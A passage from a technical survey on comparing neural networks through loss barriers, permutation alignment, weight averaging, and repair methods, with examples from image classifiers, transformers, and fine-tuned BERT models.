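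Kotama and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Zhang and Xin with small Pythia models, in which a linear map reproduced 88% of the variance in the receiver's activations after normalisation. But when the mapped activations replaced the receiver's own, the receiver did worse at tasks that required several reasoning steps. The missing 12% may have contained information that those tasks needed, or the receiver's later layers may have amplified the errors. Either way, a good reconstruction is not enough to show that one model can use another's activations as it uses its own.

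## Experiments that permute and average trained weights

Permutation alignment tests the weights themselves, which stitching and interventions leave unchanged. If two networks have learned the same units in a different order, reordering one network's units to match the other's and then averaging the weights should produce a third network that works about as well as the originals.

### The loss barrier

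Let θ_A and θ_B be the complete lists of weights of two networks with the same design. The networks on the straight line between them have the weights (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, where λ runs from 0 to 1. With L as the loss, the loss barrier is

`max over λ of { L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − [(1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B)] }`

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) use this version in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*. Ainsworth and colleagues instead subtract the plain average of the two end losses. If the loss rises evenly from 0.1 at one end to 0.5 at the other, the barrier is 0 in the first version and 0.2 in the second. The two versions agree when the end losses are equal, as Ainsworth and colleagues assume, and neither can be negative in that case. However, papers often report only the value at the midpoint, which is negative when the averaged network has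 a lower loss than the average of the two original networks' losses.

A network with two units shows why their order matters. Any number x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Network A computes this with incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, −1). Network B has the same units in the opposite order, so its incoming and outgoing weights are both (−1, 1). Both networks output x for every input x.

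If we average the weights of A and B, all four become zero and the output is always 0. With squared error on the inputs 1 and −1, the loss is 0 for A and B and 1 for their average, so the barrier is 1. If we first swap B's units back, its weights equal A's, every network on the line between them outputs x, and the barrier is 0. So a barrier between unaligned networks is not evidence that they differ.

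### Matching units by activations or by weights

Activation matching treats each layer separately.

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record the activations of every unit.
2. Make a table with A's units as rows and B's units as columns. Each entry measures how well two units agree, for example by their correlation.
3. Choose one entry from each row and each column so that the total is as large as possible.
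4. Reorder B's units accordingly, along with the weights into and out of them.

Step 3 is the assignment problem mentioned earlier. Taking the best pair first can miss the matching with the highest total correlation. Suppose A's first unit correlates 0.9 and 0.8 with B's two units, and A's second unit correlates 0.8 and 0.1. Starting with the 0.9 pair leaves a pair at 0.1, for a total of 1.0. The other matching gives 1.6.

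Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the reordering of B that brings its weights closest to A's. Reordering doesn't change the length of a list of weights, so this is the same as maximising

`⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨W₃ᴬ, P₃W₃ᴮP₂ᵀ⟩ + …`

where ⟨·, ·⟩ multiplies corresponding entries of two matrices and adds up the results, and P₁, P₂ and so on are the permutations of the hidden layers.

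Each permutation appears in two terms, which makes the problem hard. Reordering the first layer's units also reorders the columns of the second layer's weights, which affects which units in the second layer look alike. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that solving all the layers jointly is NP-hard when there are more than two layers of weights, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, their proof also rules out a fast algorithm that always comes within a fixed factor of the best total.

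They therefore settle for a good solution. Their algorithm picks a layer, holds the order of the units in the other layers fixed, and solves the assignment problem that remains. It repeats this across the layers until nothing changes. Every change raises the total and there are finitely many orderings, so the algorithm must stop, though not necessarily at the best ordering. It took 3 seconds for a network with three layers of 512 units and 33 seconds for a ResNet-50. Merging two ImageNet networks after a single pass over the layers gave about 7% accuracy, compared with 51% after running the algorithm to the end.

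Their third method, the straight-through estimator, trains the permutation to lower the averaged network's loss on labelled data. Like task-loss matching in stitching, it can select any ordering that lowers the loss, whether or not the paired units resemble each other. Activation matching is closer to direct matching.

### The conjecture that training finds a single basin

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, for wide enough networks, most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, belong to a set in which reordering each network's neurons can remove the barriers between all pairs. Researchers say that solutions with no barrier between them lie in one "basin" of the loss.

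They first measured barriers without alignment. The table gives the rise in the error rate on the training images, as a fraction. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 1,024 units | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Two convolutional layers, width 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
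| VGG-16 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10, a rise of 0.90 means the averaged network performs at chance. As the shallow networks got wider, the barrier grew and then shrank, peaking near the width at which the network could just fit its training data. Adding layers made the barrier much larger.

Testing the conjecture directly requires finding the right permutations. Exhaustive search is feasible only for a single layer of up to about 16 units, which can be ordered in about 2 × 10^13 ways. Entezari and colleagues used simulated annealing, which makes random changes and gradually stops accepting those that make the result worse. This removed the barrier for some networks on MNIST but did not reduce it for VGG or ResNet.

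Most of their evidence is therefore indirect. They made randomly reordered copies of one trained network and compared the barriers between the copies with those between separately trained networks. Across more than 3,000 networks, the two kinds of barrier were similar in size and varied similarly with width and depth.

Ainsworth and colleagues object that this result would also occur if the conjecture were false. Reordered copies have barriers because their units are in different orders. Separately trained networks could have equally high barriers even if their units differed in what they do as well as in their order. The objection is strongest for the deep networks, where nearly every barrier is at the level of guessing and could hardly be higher.

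Entezari and colleagues also prove a version of the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights. After a suitable reordering, averaging the weights of two such networks gives nearly the same output as averaging their outputs. For h hidden units and d inputs, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to

`h^(−1/(2d + 4))`

Intuitively, a wider network B is more likely to contain a close match for each unit in A. But close matches are rare when each unit has many incoming weights. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the exponent is −1/1,572, and halving the bound would take about 10^473 times as many units. The theorem explains why width might help, but it can't explain the low barriers of real networks. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhan, Li and Wu) studies two-layer ReLU networks trained to imitate another network.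 It finds that the barrier after alignment falls, rises and falls again as the width grows, a pattern called "double descent".

### Merging networks with Git Re-Basin

Ainsworth and colleagues provided more direct evidence by finding permutations that align separately trained networks. On MNIST, all three of their methods removed the barrier between networks with three layers of 512 units. On CIFAR-10, they reported the first zero barrier between separately trained ResNets. Averaging without alignment did much worse.

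ResNet-20 networks of the usual width still had a barrier after alignment, and it shrank to zero only in much wider versions. For ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, alignment reduced the barrier by 67%, and the merged network reached 51% accuracy, whereas the originals would get about 76%. Ainsworth and colleagues list other failures, including VGG networks on MNIST, networks early in training, and small networks trained at an unsuitable learning rate.

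A failure to merge narrow networks doesn't show that they have learned different things. The search may have missed a good permutation, or the networks may be related by something other than a permutation. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect the second explanation. They propose that linear maps, which need not be permutations, connect the activations of separately trained networks, and that some of these maps are also permutations when the networks are very wide. This agrees with the stitching experiments of Godfrey and colleagues, in which affine maps worked better than reordering and rescaling.

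They also merged networks trained on different data. One ResNet-20 was trained on 80% of the images from the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and 20% of the images from the other 50, and the second was trained on the rest. On test images from all 100 classes, the merged network had a lower loss than either original, but it was not more accurate than both. Averaging the originals' outputs worked better than averaging their weights, and so did training one network on all the data.

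A lower loss is weaker evidence of combined knowledge than it sounds, because loss can fall even when a network makes more mistakes. Ainsworth and colleagues merged five MNIST networks whose test losses ranged from 0.111 to 0.153, and the merged network's loss was only 0.073. Yet it misclassified 169 of the 10,000 test images, while the originals misclassified between 129 and 146. Cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes, so a merged network can lower its loss by making less confident predictions. The researchers found that merged networks were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence was closer to how often they were right.

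### Two networks that no permutation can merge

Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of networks for which every permutation fails. The task is to say whether a point (x₁, x₂) in a square has x₁ below zero and x₂ above zero. Each network has two hidden layers of two units, and both compute

`f(x) = −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂)`

which is zero when the answer is yes and negative otherwise. Network A deals with x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, and network B does the reverse. The activations in the first hidden layer are

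`A: (1 − x₁, ReLU(−x₂))    B: (ReLU(x₁), 1 + x₂)`

If we average the weights without reordering the units, every weight in the hidden layers cancels, and the output is −1 for all points. The other three orderings don't work either.

Stitching, by contrast, succeeds on A and B. The affine map T(u, v) = (1 − u, 1 − v) sends A's first-layer activations to (x₁, 1 − ReLU(−x₂)), from which B's remaining layers compute f(x) exactly. The same map works from B to A. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and have a stitching penalty of zero in both directions even though no permutation aligns them.

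Although the two networks compute the same function, their first layers discard different information. A's discards how far x₂ is above zero, and B's discards how far x₁ is below zero, so the two layers have different invariances.

The example doesn't refute the conjecture, because Ainsworth and colleagues chose the weights by hand and the conjecture concerns only solutions that SGD finds. They conclude that SGD must favour solutions that can be merged, but leave the reason open.

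### The collapse of variance and its repair

Even well-aligned networks often fail when averaged, because their signals fade from layer to layer. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, trace this to a simple piece of statistics. In the first layer of the averaged network, a unit's input to the nonlinearity is the average of the corresponding inputs X₁ and X₂ in the originals. If X₁ and X₂ have equal variance and correlation ρ, then

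`variance of the average = (0.5 + 0.5ρ) × variance of X₁`

After alignment, the correlation was typically about 0.4, so averaging reduces the variance to 70% of the original. This calculation isn't exact for later layers, but if each of ten layers kept 70% of the variance, less than 3% would remain. In an averaged network with 35 layers, the variance was almost zero in the last layers, so they produced nearly the same activations for every image.

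Their repair rescales and shifts each unit (or each grid in a convolutional layer) so that its mean and standard deviation match the averages of those in the originals. It needs about 5,000 training images but no labels. The table gives the accuracy of networks halfway between two aligned originals.

| Network and data | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
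| ResNet-20 at 8 times the usual width, BatchNorm, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20 at 8 times the usual width, LayerNorm, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50 at double width, ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

The original ResNet-18 networks were 95.5% accurate, so the repair nearly closed the gap. On ImageNet, the repaired ResNet-50 was still 20 points below the originals, and the double-width version 13 points below.

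BatchNorm and LayerNorm both rescale activations. At test time, BatchNorm uses fixed values from training, so it doesn't correct for the shrunken signal, whereas LayerNorm computes new values for each input. Jordan and colleagues point out that Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced BatchNorm with LayerNorm in their CIFAR-10 ResNets. This explains why those networks merged without a repair, while earlier researchers who used a strong alignment method on standard ResNets had not got the barrier below 16 percentage points.

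A repaired merge is still evidence about the original networks, because the repair can't learn the task. For a layer of 64 grids, the repair sets 128 numbers, compared with 4,160 in an affine stitching layer, and it computes them only from means and standard deviations. It can't rearrange clusters of classes or mix the signals of different units. Any ability the repaired network has to classify images must therefore come from the averaged weights.

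A correlation of 0.4 is also compatible with substantial common content. If 40% of the variance in each unit's signal comes from a part common to both networks, and the other 60% from a private part unrelated between them, averaging preserves the common part and halves the variance of the private part to 30%. The result has 70% of the original variance, and the common part's share of it rises from 40% to 57%. Restoring the scale therefore amplifies a signal in which the common part has a larger share than before, at least in the first layer, where the arithmetic is exact.

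However, a repaired network no longer lies on the straight line between the originals, as Jordan and colleagues acknowledge. They say that standard networks of practical width seem to need this kind of repair. Their results therefore support the claim that aligned units have something in common more strongly than they support the single-basin conjecture as stated.

### What weight matching aligns

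In *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024) found that alignment does not make the two sets of weights nearly equal, so near-equality cannot explain why a merge works. They measured how much weight matching shortened the distance between two networks. They also estimated the barrier from the slope and curvature of the loss around each network, which should be accurate if the networks are close enough. The last column gives the actual barrier at the midpoint.

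| Network and data | Reduction in distance | Estimated barrier | Actual barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 2.96 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 7.52 | 0.17 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 17.9% | 0.93 | −0.18 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 20.3% | 0.04 | −0.03 |

The aligned networks were still far apart, and on three of the four tasks the estimate was much too high.

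Ito and colleagues explain the low barriers by splitting each weight matrix into components using singular value decomposition. Each component takes the part of the layer's input that lies along one direction, multiplies it by a number called the singular value, and outputs the result along another direction. Separately trained networks had almost the same singular values in their hidden layers, but the directions of their components were unrelated before alignment. Weight matching mainly aligned the directions with large singular values. The layers' inputs lay mostly along these directions, so these directions largely determined the outputs.

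Suppose two weight matrices each have one component with singular value 3 and a hundred with singular value 1, and all the components of one matrix are initially orthogonal to those of the other. The squared distance between the matrices is 2 × (9 + 100) = 218. Aligning only the largest components reduces the squared distance to 200, so the distance falls by 4%. But if the inputs lie almost entirely along that component, the two layers now produce nearly the same output.

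The alignment was modest. On a scale where 1 means that all directions match, the larger directions of VGG-11 and ResNet-20 reached at most about 0.2. A successful merge after weight matching is therefore evidence that the networks process some dominant directions similarly, but a large part of their weights may have nothing in common. Activation matching gave similar results.

The straight-through method gave equally low barriers for a different reason, since its search minimised the loss of the averaged network. It hardly changed the distance between the weights of the larger networks, and the alignment of their singular directions stayed close to zero (0.04 for VGG-11 and 0.01 for ResNet-20). A low barrier from this method is therefore weaker evidence that the networks share information, just as a low stitching penalty is weaker evidence when the stitching layer was trained on the labels.

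### How averaging is related to stitching

*Layerwise linear feature connectivity* is a stricter condition than a low barrier, which concerns only the averaged network's loss. It requires the averaged network's activations at every layer to be a weighted average of the originals' activations. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) introduced the idea and studied it in two kinds of network pairs. In the first, researchers trained the networks separately and then aligned them. In the second, called spawning, the networks shared the first part of their training and then continued separately, so their units already corresponded.

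A little algebra connects the condition to stitching. Let z_A and z_B be the aligned networks' activations at one layer, and W_A and W_B the weights of the next. If the averaged network has the activations ½(z_A + z_B), its next layer computes

`½(W_A + W_B) · ½(z_A + z_B) = ¼(W_A z_A + W_B z_B) + ¼(W_A z_B + W_B z_A)`

The first bracket contains what each network computes from its own activations. The second contains W_A z_B, which A's next layer computes from B's activations. This is a stitch with B as the sender and A as the receiver, whose map may only reorder units. The second bracket also contains W_B z_A, the stitch in the opposite direction.

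For the condition to hold before the nonlinearity, the right side must equal ½(W_A z_A + W_B z_B), so the two brackets must be equal. This is the same as

`(W_A − W_B)(z_A − z_B) = 0`

The condition means that the weights may differ only in directions along which the activations agree. If both reordered stitches reproduce what the receiver would have computed by itself, the brackets are equal and the condition holds. The condition can also hold when the stitches don't reproduce those values, because only the sum has to match. For example, one stitch's value could be too large and the other's too small by the same amount.

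The nonlinearity adds a second requirement, that the ReLU of the average equal the average of the ReLUs. This holds for a unit whose input has the same sign in both networks. It fails when the inputs are 1 and −1, because the ReLU of their average is 0 and the average of their ReLUs is 0.5.

When these requirements hold at every layer and the network made by averaging two networks' weights performs well, that is good evidence that each can use the other's activations, at least in combination. But the averaged network can also perform well when the stitches contribute nothing.

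### Very wide networks that need no alignment

In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of separately trained networks without reordering their units. They used fully connected and VGG-11 networks at 16 times the usual width and ResNet-20 at 32 times. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the averaged networks lost.

| Network and data | No reordering | After weight matching |
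|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The table shows that alignment was hardly necessary for merging these networks. The losses after weight matching varied too much between merges to show that alignment does harm. Randomly reordering the units before averaging also left the accuracy high. The loss, however, stayed too high until the researchers rescaled the final scores by a single number, which doesn't change which class scores highest.

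The networks could share a set of weights because they mostly used different units. In each network, only a small fraction of the units carried much signal, and the active units of the two networks overlapped less as the width increased. The products of each network's weights with the other's activations, W_A z_B and W_B z_A, were also close to zero.

The earlier example illustrates this if each network has four units instead of two. Let network A compute x with units 1 and 2 and leave the others at zero, and let network B compute x with units 3 and 4. The averaged network now outputs x/2 instead of 0, and multiplying by 2 recovers x. If units 3 and 4 had computed an unrelated quantity y, the averaged network would have output x/4 + y/4, because the two computations would run side by side and their outputs would be added.

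So the average of two very wide networks can work as an ensemble, combining two sets of predictions, even if the networks have no features in common. In this regime the barrier is low but stitching fails, because feeding B's activations to A's next layer in any random order would give that layer almost no signal. A trained affine map might still make the stitch work by mapping B's active directions onto the ones A's weights respond to.

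This weakens the usual explanation of why wider networks are easier to merge. Width may provide more candidate permutations and closer matches between units, but it also lets two networks be averaged with less interference between them. A simple control is to average the same networks with their units in a random order. If that works as well as averaging them after alignment, the merge is not evidence that their units match.

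The control does not undermine all the earlier results, since unaligned averages did much worse in Ainsworth and colleagues' experiments. The effect also depends on training. Ito and colleagues mostly used a weight decay of 0.003, six times the value Ainsworth and colleagues used for their CIFAR networks. With a weight decay of 0.0001, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 had large barriers again, probably because weaker decay left more units active. The experiments covered only fairly simple image datasets.

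### Weak and strong connectivity

Aligning two networks is easier than aligning a whole collection. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) separates two claims that earlier work had run together:

- **Weak linear connectivity:** for each pair of networks, some permutation removes the barrier.
- **Strong linear connectivity:** each network has one permutation that removes its barriers with all the other networks at once.

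The informal version of the conjecture by Entezari and colleagues is a strong claim because it requires a single reordering for each network in the set. According to the 2024 paper, existing evidence supported only the weak claim. The paper also reports that when researchers average three networks instead of two, the barriers shrink as the networks get wider. It presents this as the first evidence that strong connectivity may be possible under some conditions.

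Strong connectivity would suggest that training tends to produce the same set of units in every network, in a different order. Weak connectivity requires only that each pair of networks has something in common, which may differ from pair to pair. If a unit in network A has a correlation of 0.4 with its partner in B and with its partner in C, the correlation between the two partners could be anything from −0.68 to 1. The partners may each match a different part of A's unit and have nothing in common with each other.

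In 2024, Ito and colleagues ran such a test by aligning B and C to A, then measuring the barrier between B and C, which they had never aligned with each other. This barrier was smaller after weight matching than after the straight-through method, and the large singular directions of B and C partly matched. Weight matching had evidently found some structure common to all three networks, not just an ordering that suited each pair.

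*Simultaneous linear connectivity* also reports that one permutation can align two networks throughout training, with low barriers at each step, and that the same holds through repeated pruning, which removes weights. Ainsworth and colleagues could not find a good permutation early in training, but they cite Benzing and colleagues, who showed that a permutation from the end of training can connect two networks at initialisation. If so, the starting weights partly determine which unit takes which role. Networks that start from the same weights therefore already have their units in a common order, although they may lose it if their weights diverge enough during training.

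### Why transformers need rotations as well

A permutation search can succeed only if the network's design allows the right changes of coordinates. Ainsworth and colleagues list ConvNeXt as a known failure because it has surprisingly few permutation symmetries. ConvNeXt is a convolutional design in which many filters each act on a single channel. Transformers have many symmetries that are not permutations, which a permutation search misses.

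The main one concerns the residual stream, where no nonlinearity acts on individual coordinates. If we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation Q, and every matrix that reads from it by Qᵀ, the two cancel and nothing changes downstream. The normalisation step between the stream and each layer does not interfere if it only divides the vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. Many transformers also multiply each coordinate by a trained number, but we can first absorb these numbers into the reading matrices. A normalisation that subtracts the mean requires a similar adjustment.

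Attention heads have even more freedom. A head compares a query W_Q x with a key W_K y by taking their inner product. If A is an invertible matrix, replacing W_Q with AW_Q and W_K with (A⁻¹)ᵀW_K leaves every inner product the same, as long as no other operation, such as a position-dependent rotation, is applied to the queries and keys first. Only the hidden units of the feedforward layers are limited to permutations or something close to them, because a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately.

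A permutation search would miss some rotations that leave a transformer's function unchanged. For example, if the stream has an even number of coordinates, we can flip the sign of every coordinate by rotating the stream 180 degrees in separate planes. The transformer still computes exactly the same function, but if we average its weights with the original's, all the matrices that read from or write to the stream become zero. Reordering can't repair this in general, because it never changes a sign. With other rotations the signs may stay the same, but the best permutation can still leave every unit with only a weak match, as in the earlier numerical example.

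Permutation alignment can fail between a transformer and a rotated copy of itself, so its failure between two transformers is poor evidence that they have different content. A fair test would search over rotations for the residual stream, invertible matrices for the attention heads, and permutations for the feedforward units.

*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) analyzes a simpler case, networks without any nonlinearity, whose layers allow every invertible change of coordinates. When the weights are invertible, some perfect solutions lie in separate regions, with no path of perfect solutions between them. Suitable permutations bring these solutions into the same region. Whether a permutation is suitable depends on whether it consists of an odd or even number of swaps, not on which units it pairs. Permutations can thus make networks easier to connect, at least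 by curved paths, without matching any features.

Allowing rotations makes alignment easier to achieve. For a stream of 768 coordinates, a rotation has 294,528 free parameters, about half as many as an affine stitching layer of the same width. Unlike a stitching layer, such a rotation adds no computing power, because each network still computes exactly what it did before. It is risky to choose the rotation by the averaged network's loss, as the straight-through method does with permutations. Fitting it to activations or weights, and then measuring the barrier on fresh inputs, would give stronger evidence that the two networks' layers match.

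## Whether aligned networks use the same features

A low loss barrier does not by itself show that permutation alignment has paired units with the same role, because a merged network can classify images well whatever cues the original networks relied on. One check is to align networks known to rely on different cues, as Smith and colleagues did with stitching. Another is to compare the original networks directly by counting how many units in one have a close counterpart in the other.

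### Networks trained with and without a planted cue

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a 3 × 3 box to CIFAR-10 images at a position that depended on the class. Networks trained on these images relied on the box because it was easier to learn than the objects, while networks trained on ordinary images did not use it. Moving the box to a random position sharply reduced the accuracy of the box-trained networks but did not affect that of the others.

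Lubana and colleagues call two networks "mechanistically similar" if the same changes to the input leave their losses unchanged. This definition covers only the cues that the networks' answers depend on, not everything their representations contain.

They then paired box-trained networks with ordinary ones, using ResNet-18 and an older design, VGG-13. Both networks in a pair did well on images with the box, but the straight line between their weights had a barrier, which activation matching did not remove. They found the same with coloured boxes on CIFAR-100, and with CIFAR-10 images joined to pictures of clothes. Curved paths without a barrier were easy to find, but the networks along them differed in how they responded to changes in the cue.

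This result lacks a control, so it may not show that alignment succeeds where stitching failed. Jordan and colleagues' aligned ResNet-18 networks also merged badly before repair, although they had the same training and presumably used similar cues. Lubana and colleagues don't describe a repair, or a pair of separately trained ResNet-18 networks that both used the box. The barrier they found may therefore have little to do with the box.

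One of their smaller experiments does include the control. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on artificial data in which two attributes each predicted the label. A single threshold on the simple attribute separated the two classes, while the values of the complex attribute fell into five bands that alternated between the classes. Two networks that relied on the complex attribute had no barrier after alignment, and two that relied on the simple one had none even before alignment. When one network relied on the simple attribute and the other on the complex one, the barrier remained after alignment.

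A proof accompanies this experiment. In the small network, every hidden unit has the same positive outgoing weight. When two matched units have inputs of opposite sign, the averaged unit's output is too low, as in the earlier example of 1 and −1. Because all the outgoing weights are positive, these shortfalls cannot cancel, so the averaged network is exactly right only if each pair of matched units is active on the same inputs. Lubana and colleagues argue informally that attributes of different complexity need units that are active on different shares of the inputs, so no reordering can match them. In ordinary networks, the outgoing weights have both signs, so the shortfalls could cancel.

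### What a barrier implies about cues

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two trained networks have a barrier between them even after allowing for symmetries such as reordering, they must rely on different mechanisms. Their theorem is closer to the converse, that if two networks rely on attributes of different complexity, there must be a barrier between them. They nevertheless present it as verifying the conjecture in a simplified setting.

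Lubana and colleagues' conjecture cannot hold for arbitrary weights, and they restrict it to solutions that training finds. Ainsworth and colleagues built two networks by hand that compute the same function on every input, and so use the same cues, yet no reordering of the neurons removes the loss barrier between them.

The theorem is more useful for interpreting a successful merge. It implies that networks without a barrier do not rely on cues of different complexity, at least in the small model. If the cues are equally complex, a low barrier may mean nothing. Suppose every robin has colour 1 and shape 1, and every blackbird has colour −1 and shape −1. Network A outputs the colour and network B the shape, so both are always right. Averaging their weights gives

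`output = ½ · colour + ½ · shape`

which is also right for every bird. The barrier is zero, although the networks have no cue in common. Only a doctored bird with colour 1 and shape −1 reveals the difference, because A outputs 1, B outputs −1 and the average outputs 0.

Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that linear models behave this way, but argue that the problem should not arise in practice because a network trained on data with two equally simple cues would learn both. Their argument does not apply to training sets like Smith and colleagues' Colour and Digit images, where each network has only one cue to learn.

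The same false positive could occur in nonlinear networks if they are wide enough, since Ito and colleagues' very wide merged networks behaved like ensembles. A colour network and a shape network of that width might merge in the same way, but Ito and colleagues did not test such a pair.

### Barriers after fine-tuning

In another experiment, Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images with the box and then fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on images without it. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually had no barrier with the original and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box. The same happened at any learning rate if the box had indicated the class in every original training image.

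Here the barrier does distinguish pairs with the same cue from pairs with different cues. But a larger learning rate also moves the weights further, and distance alone can raise a barrier. Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, derive the approximation

`barrier at the midpoint ≈ ⅛ · dᵀHd`

where d is the difference between the two sets of weights and H measures how sharply the loss curves around the two networks. Doubling the distance in the same direction quadruples the barrier. They trained copies of a ResNet-20 that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately on the same data. The earlier the copies separated, the higher the barrier between them, although nothing in the data encouraged them to use different cues. The approximation worked fairly well for these copies. It was far too high for most of the separately trained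 and aligned networks that Ito and colleagues studied in 2024, so it does not explain every barrier.

Lubana and colleagues also reversed the experiment by creating a barrier to see whether this would change the network's reliance on the cue. They fine-tuned networks on 2,500 images without the cue and added two terms to the loss. One rewarded a barrier, up to a fixed height, between the new weights and the old. The other pulled together the average representations of images with and without the cue. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-100 when 70% of the original training images had the cue. In the last column, the correct label is the one the cue indicates, so high accuracy means the network relies on the cue.

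| Fine-tuning method | No cue | Random cue | Cue kept, image replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 40.3% | 12.3% | 89.8% |
| Representation term only | 40.2% | 13.7% | 88.9% |
| Barrier and representation terms | 38.5% | 34.7% | 21.2% |

Only the version with the barrier term largely stopped relying on the cue. On CIFAR-10, the representation term produced most of the change by itself, so the barrier term was not always necessary. These results are better evidence that barriers and cues are linked than a correlation would be. But the experiment compares a network with its own earlier weights, whose units already correspond, so it does not test permutation alignment.

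### Language models that generalise differently

Language models provide similar evidence without a planted cue. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes the 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT that Ding and colleagues later compared. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training data and the starting weights of the final classifier. They scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, the standard test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and pairs of copies gave the same answer to an average of 93.1% of the questions.

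The misleading sentence pairs on which their accuracy varied so much come from a set called HANS. For example, "the pilot thanked the singer" contains the same words as "the singer thanked the pilot" but does not follow from it. A model that only checks for overlapping words gets this pair wrong.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took the five copies that did best on such pairs and the five that did worst, and averaged their weights two at a time in different proportions. They found barriers in the ordinary MNLI loss between good and bad copies, but hardly any between copies of the same kind. They then sorted all 100 copies into two clusters by the barriers between them, without looking at their HANS scores.

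| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster (12 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on misleading pairs with the same words | 30.1% | 9.6% |

Barriers measured on ordinary sentences predicted how the models would behave on misleading ones. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Models in the larger cluster take account of syntax but use a different shortcut, treating any clause or phrase in a sentence as implied by it.

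They also checked for permutations using Ainsworth and colleagues' methods and found no better order for the units, as one would expect for models that started from the same pretrained weights. They acknowledge that the search may have missed a better permutation, but shuffled units are an unlikely cause of these barriers.

The link between clusters and behaviour was weaker elsewhere:

- **Paraphrases.** Among 100 models trained to recognise duplicate questions, the two clusters had average F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 0.436 and 0.424 on the misleading pairs. Ordinary test scores separated the clusters more cleanly.
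- **Grammar.** Among 48 models trained to recognise acceptable sentences, a single outlier accounted for all the substantial barriers. It was also the best on sentences from new sources.
- **RoBERTa.** This model has BERT's design but longer pretraining. Its fine-tuned copies had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters.
- **Classifier first.** When Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's final classifier before the rest of the model, the clusters largely disappeared, but the spread of scores on misleading pairs changed only slightly.

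The last result suggests that models can differ in strategy without a barrier between them. Even within the larger MNLI cluster, accuracy on misleading pairs had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Distance could again explain the barriers, since the plain distance between two models' weights also predicted their behaviour well.

### Whether a low barrier separates cues better than a stitch

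A test can show whether two networks use the same cue only if it gives different results for pairs that use the same cue and pairs that use different cues. The table compares the main experiments on this point.

| Experiment | Same or similar cues | Different cues |
|---|---|---|
| Stitching ResNet-18 on coloured digits | nearly always succeeds | nearly always succeeds |
| Averaging aligned ResNet-18 networks without repair | barrier | barrier |
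| Averaging aligned networks with one hidden layer | no barrier | barrier |
| Averaging fine-tuned copies of BERT on MNLI | little or no barrier | barrier |

Neither stitching nor unrepaired averaging distinguishes ResNet-18 networks that use the same cues from those that use different ones. Almost any pair can be stitched because the stitching layer is so flexible, while unrepaired averaging is so fragile that it fails even when the networks use similar cues. When networks with the same cues do merge, a low barrier has been a better sign of shared cues than a successful stitch. So far this has happened with small artificial networks and with networks that share their pretrained weights.

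No published experiment appears to have tested permutation alignment as severely as Smith and colleagues tested stitching. Researchers could do so with the same coloured digits by training several colour networks and several shape networks from different random starts, aligning every pair, applying Jordan and colleagues' repair and measuring the barrier on images where colour and shape agree. A failure to merge a colour network with a shape network would be informative only if networks that use the same cue merged well. Averaging the networks with their units in random order would show whether the merged network is only an ensemble. Lubana and colleagues' theory predicts a barrier between colour and shape networks, because colour is the simpler cue.

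### Matching units one by one

Comparing units directly avoids some of these difficulties because it does not depend on whether an averaged network works. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared image classifiers that had the same design but different random initial weights. Some units had a single counterpart in the other network, which a permutation can find. Others matched only as part of a small group, so a permutation would miss them. The results suggest that such networks often represent the same subspace but divide it differently among their units, as in the earlier example of two features rotated by 45 degrees.

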